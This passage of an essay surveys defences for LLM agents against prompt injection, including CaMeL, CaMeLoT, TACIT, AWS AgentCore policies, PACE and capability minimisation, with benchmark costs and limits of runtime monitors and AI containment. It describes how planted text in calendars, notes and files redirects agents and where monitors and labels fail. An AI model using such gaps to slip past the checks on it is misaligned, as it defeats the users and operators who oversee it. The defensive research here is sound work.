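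The developers also have to foresee every request. For an assistant that finds files from vague descriptions, such as "tax-related PDFs", Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a fixed menu of actions would lose most of the benefit of using a language model. Users would probably first ask for actions with blanks to fill in, such as a database query with a space for a product's name. The design already allows these, and Wikipedia's templates also started with blanks.

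With a fixed plan, the agent can use several tools in order, but it must commit to them before it reads anything from outside. If a user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the agent plans one call that reads the calendar and another that emails John. The surrounding software refuses any other call, so a malicious calendar entry can't add a third one. The entry can still change the email's contents, because they come from the calendar.

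The protection depends on which tools the plan includes. If an agent commits to a plan that includes the commands for finding and moving files, a planted instruction could still cause it to move confidential files to a public network drive.

A fixed plan also can't respond to what the agent finds, so a database agent can't look at a result and decide that it needs another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email agents to lose little, because their sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what a message says. But even "tell my regular collaborators I'll be away next week" means sending an unknown number of emails, so the plan needs a loop, which is probably the first feature users would ask for.

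When a task requires reading untrusted text, the main agent can use a second, quarantined model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the agent could give each file to a separate copy of the quarantined model, which answers yes or no to whether the file is one of them. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent do anything else.

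### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model. The plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version leaves out arbitrary `while` loops, so a plan has conditions and limited loops, much like a program in Karper's FOR language.

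Suppose a user asks, "Find Bob's address in the notes from our last meeting and email him the budget."

1. A privileged model reads the request but not the notes or the budget. It writes a program that reads the notes, extracts Bob's address, reads the budget and emails it to that address.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It reads the notes and labels them with their source and the people who may read them. Other people can edit the notes, so it treats them as untrusted.
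3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. The address inherits the notes' labels.
4. The interpreter reads the budget, which only the user and the finance team may see, and labels it accordingly.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". In this example, it allows the email only if the recipient may read everything in it.

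If someone has planted a false address in the notes, the quarantined model may return it. The program doesn't change, and the policy blocks the email because the attacker isn't permitted to read the budget. But if Bob isn't on the finance team, the policy also blocks the email the user wanted. A stricter policy that required the address to come from a trusted source would make the task impossible even if Bob were on the team.

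CaMeL's agent can act only through its connected tools, and only in ways its policies don't deny. Cloudflare's Code Mode also runs a model's program against a fixed set of functions, but unlike CaMeL, it doesn't label each piece of data with its source.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, includes 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

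Other researchers found larger losses. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a competing defence and report tests of CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL's banking tasks with the policy checks on and off.

| Test | Compared with | Comparison score | CaMeL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Undefended agent | 84% | 77% |
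| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | Undefended agent | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | CaMeL with policies off | 66.7% | 37.5% |

These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they can differ without any of them being wrong. The choice of model matters a great deal. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's own evaluation, in which CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

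The comparison by Garby and colleagues is the most informative about the policies because it varied only the policies. Across two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. CaMeL's use of two separate models therefore stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policies stopped the few that remained, but they also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The test has only 16 different banking tasks, though, and its attacks weren't designed to defeat CaMeL. The policies would probably have to stop more attacks if the attacker knew the system.

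CaMeL also fails at some tasks because it has to write the program without seeing the data. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 cases, neither CaMeL nor their extension of it did what the user wanted, even though the policies allowed the plan. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its format, but CaMeL's program has to process the result before the planning model sees it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL became reasonably useful only after developers added the format of every tool's output to its description, which they need to do only once for each tool.

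The extra planning and reading also use tokens. In tests with small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured an average of 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent.

### Pressure to widen CaMeL

CaMeL needs longer plans to operate ordinary software through the screen. The plans for this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The longer plans have to prepare for many things that might appear on the screen, and a language model decides 24 of the 40 branches. Planted text that fools this model still can't add an action, but it can influence which of the prepared actions the program takes.

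A model can also widen what a plan allows, even if no one adds a feature. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. This loop was a small interpreter, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Two of the five successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' tests worked this way.

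For such tasks, Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the model mark an untrusted value as trusted, as long as it does so in its plan before reading outside data. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, this raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Only two attacks on Randori succeeded in 1,296 runs with three models, and both used this exception. The user had told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

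*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends writing plans in a smaller language with strict data types, which would make them easier to analyse before they run. However, this would give users who already find CaMeL too limited even less reason to choose it.

### What a monitor can enforce

CaMeL's interpreter is a monitor, software that watches a program's actions and can stop it before it takes a forbidden one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out exactly which rules such a monitor can enforce. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as showing that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

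A program breaks a safety property at a particular moment, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. "Never email the budget to an outsider" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent just before it sends the email. The monitor can't enforce "Close every incident ticket you open" this way, because the agent might still close a ticket no matter how long it has been open, and stopping the agent would leave the ticket open. A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce some additional rules, for example by closing the ticket itself.

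Confidentiality is also not a safety property, because a single run doesn't reveal whether a program has leaked anything. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) quote Schneider's explanation. Suppose an agent reads the budget and then emails "yes" to a stranger. The stranger learns something if the agent would have sent "no" for a smaller budget, but nothing if it would have sent "yes" whatever the budget said. The monitor sees the same email in both cases.

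CaMeL replaces this comparison between runs with a rule about a single run, which uses labels to forbid sending a value to anyone who may not read it. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the rule only approximates confidentiality, so it can block messages that reveal nothing secret and allow some that leak secrets. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL labels a variable if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it alone, which can be just as revealing. This is a classic difficulty for monitors that track only the steps a program takes. They also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text removed its "untrusted" label, which looks like an ordinary bug.

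CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids part of Schneider's limit by examining the plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a finite map of possible steps, and a tool called a model checker then explores every path through the map. The checker can establish, for example, that every path that opens a ticket later closes it. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the seven because those plans broke rules that CaMeL can't express.

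To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that any loop might stop after any number of passes, so it rejects some safe plans. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeLoT leaves them to CaMeL's interpreter.

### Letting a compiler check the agent's code

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, lets an agent write in most of Scala, a general-purpose language. A program can use a file or a network connection only if it holds a value that represents it. The compiler records which of these values each function can use. Confidential data arrives in a sealed container, and the agent's code can process it only with functions that hold none of these values. The compiler rejects any program that could print or send the data, so that program never runs.

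The language still has loops and recursion, but its compiler, like the Linux verifier, rejects any program it can't show to be safe in one specific respect. The compiler doesn't predict what the program will compute.

TACIT did little to reduce the number of tasks agents completed. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, possibly because error messages from the compiler helped them. On a test of software repairs, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In a separate security test, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. When the researchers removed the seals, one of these models, MiniMax M2.5, leaked secrets in eight of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them or tried to trick the agent into revealing them.

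TACIT can't detect unwise actions that its rules allow, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. It also can't inspect other programs an agent starts, so it relies on a list of permitted commands for those. Users would probably widen that list first, as they have with Claude Code's lists.

### Checking calls outside the agent

Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, puts the restriction between the agent and its tools. The agent can run any program, but its tool calls go through a gateway. AWS says the gateway evaluates every request before allowing access to a tool and, once a company attaches a policy, blocks everything by default. A policy might let a support agent issue refunds of up to $100 and refuse larger ones. Policies are written in the policy language Cedar, so the company can analyse them without understanding the agent.

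How many tasks this rules out depends on the policies a company writes. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), staff can describe a rule in ordinary language and the service will convert it into Cedar. Someone still has to check that the Cedar version matches the intended rule. The gateway also can't stop an agent from reaching the same data by another route, such as a shell with its own network connection.

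Customers can use interceptors for checks that Cedar can't express. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes these as custom programs that run before or after each tool call. For example, a rule that depends on an agent's earlier calls needs a record of those calls. Interceptors reduce the need to extend Cedar, much as webhooks do for CEL in Kubernetes, but Cedar's solver can't analyse interceptors.

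*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a check just before each call is useful even if someone has already reviewed the agent's add-ons. Its example is an add-on that combines written instructions for the model with code that emails whatever text the model supplies. One version of the instructions tells the model to use a standard message, and another tells it to include a password. The code is the same in both versions, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell them apart. Just before the email is sent, however, software can compare its actual contents and recipient with the user's request.

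PACE makes this comparison, and on eight benchmarks it lowered task completion by at most three percentage points. The tested version can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee that the researchers prove for a stricter version.

### Showing only the tools for the next step

Uppala's filter gave each role a fixed list of tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) proposed working out a new list at every step. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The agent sees a tool only if it lies on the best path to the user's goal. If the tool is risky, a trusted source must also have confirmed the facts that authorise it. For example, an agent never sees the tool for sending email when asked to summarise one, and when asked to send one, it sees the tool only after the software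 has a confirmed recipient.

To choose a path, the software adds the number of steps to λ times the total risk, where λ is a number the operator sets. Reading a file has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible action such as a payment 4. At the default setting of λ = 2, one irreversible action counts as much as eight extra steps, so the software prefers a path that avoids the irreversible action if that path is fewer than eight steps longer.

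On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this design stopped agents from seeing risky tools without authorisation and maintained their success on tasks that needed those tools. Tests on seven commercially hosted models gave similar results. The protection failed when planted text could forge an authorisation. The benchmark treats the tool that reads emails as a trusted source, on the assumption that it takes the recipient from verified data and not from the message. A developer who overlooked this and trusted a tool that takes the recipient from the message would remove the protection without noticing.

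The method doesn't limit what an agent does with an authorised tool. Users who tire of confirming recipients would probably ask for lasting confirmations, like the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code.

### A message language that its users can extend

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a language for messages between agents, designed with the expectation that its users would want to extend it. The language starts with eight basic kinds of message, such as "tell" and "ask", and agents can define new kinds and teach them to each other while they run. For example, a logistics firm's agents might define "track shipment", which expands into an ordinary "tell" message with the package number and route filled in.

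Three rules limit these definitions:

- A definition can't refer to itself, either directly or through other definitions.
- It must declare limits on nesting, size and checking time, and these can't exceed 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
- It can't change the eight basic messages.

The software also expands each message only once and never expands the result. This blocks the repeated substitution that makes cyclic tag systems universal and that let attackers overload Log4j. O'Connor used Lean to prove that a simple program with one stack can still decide whether a message is valid, however many definitions an agent installs. He also proved that no message has two readings, regardless of the number of definitions. Receiving agents check the rules themselves before they accept a definition.

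Users would soon need things that a CBCL definition can't do, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, calculating a checksum or confirming that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. O'Connor says agents must do such work in their own code, where CBCL's guarantees don't apply. The tests covered the language's speed and its resistance to malicious definitions, so they don't show how many tasks agents would fail because of its limits.

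CBCL restricts the form of messages but does not address authority, so a valid message can contain a request to empty a bank account. "Tell" messages can also contain ordinary sentences, so a prompt injection could still manipulate a language model that reads them. Two agents that keep answering each other can also create the loop and memory that CBCL excludes from any single message.

### Whether computability rules out containment

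*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will do no harm. The paper considers a containment program that predicts whether an AI's behaviour would harm people and stops it if so. It assumes that the AI could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

The proof adapts the earlier argument about a program that outputs an address outside the company, replacing that output with harming people.

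An operator doesn't have to accept every program. The operator can run only programs that a checker has approved, as CaMeLoT and TACIT do, or limit a program's authority without predicting what the program will do, as Lampson's confinement rules do. Neither method conflicts with the theorem, and both work the same way however intelligent the program's author is, as long as the checker and the limits have no mistakes.

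That condition is hard to meet. The bugs in CaMeL's labels and the 13 bugs in the Linux proof checker show how easily mistakes get into software of this kind. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that their interpreter handles labels correctly, which rules out one kind of error, but a developer must still label each source of data properly and put checks on the right tools.

The reply also applies only to what the model writes. The model itself isn't in a class of programs that anyone can check this way, so all of its influence has to pass through the checked interface. But people act on the model's answers, as they do on those of Lampson's confined program, and checking an email's recipients doesn't show whether its advice is sound.

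A checker also needs a precise rule, so designers replace "do no harm" with rules such as "never pay an account that came from an untrusted source". When Randori paid the attacker, it was following its user's request to pay whoever the file named. Garby and colleagues think tracking the flow of data can't prevent such cases. A rule that blocked the attack would also block the user's legitimate payment, since only the contents of the file differ.

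Like a total language, a checker that never approves an unsafe program will exclude some harmless ones, no matter how much its designers improve it. Users who need those programs will have a reasonable case for an exception.
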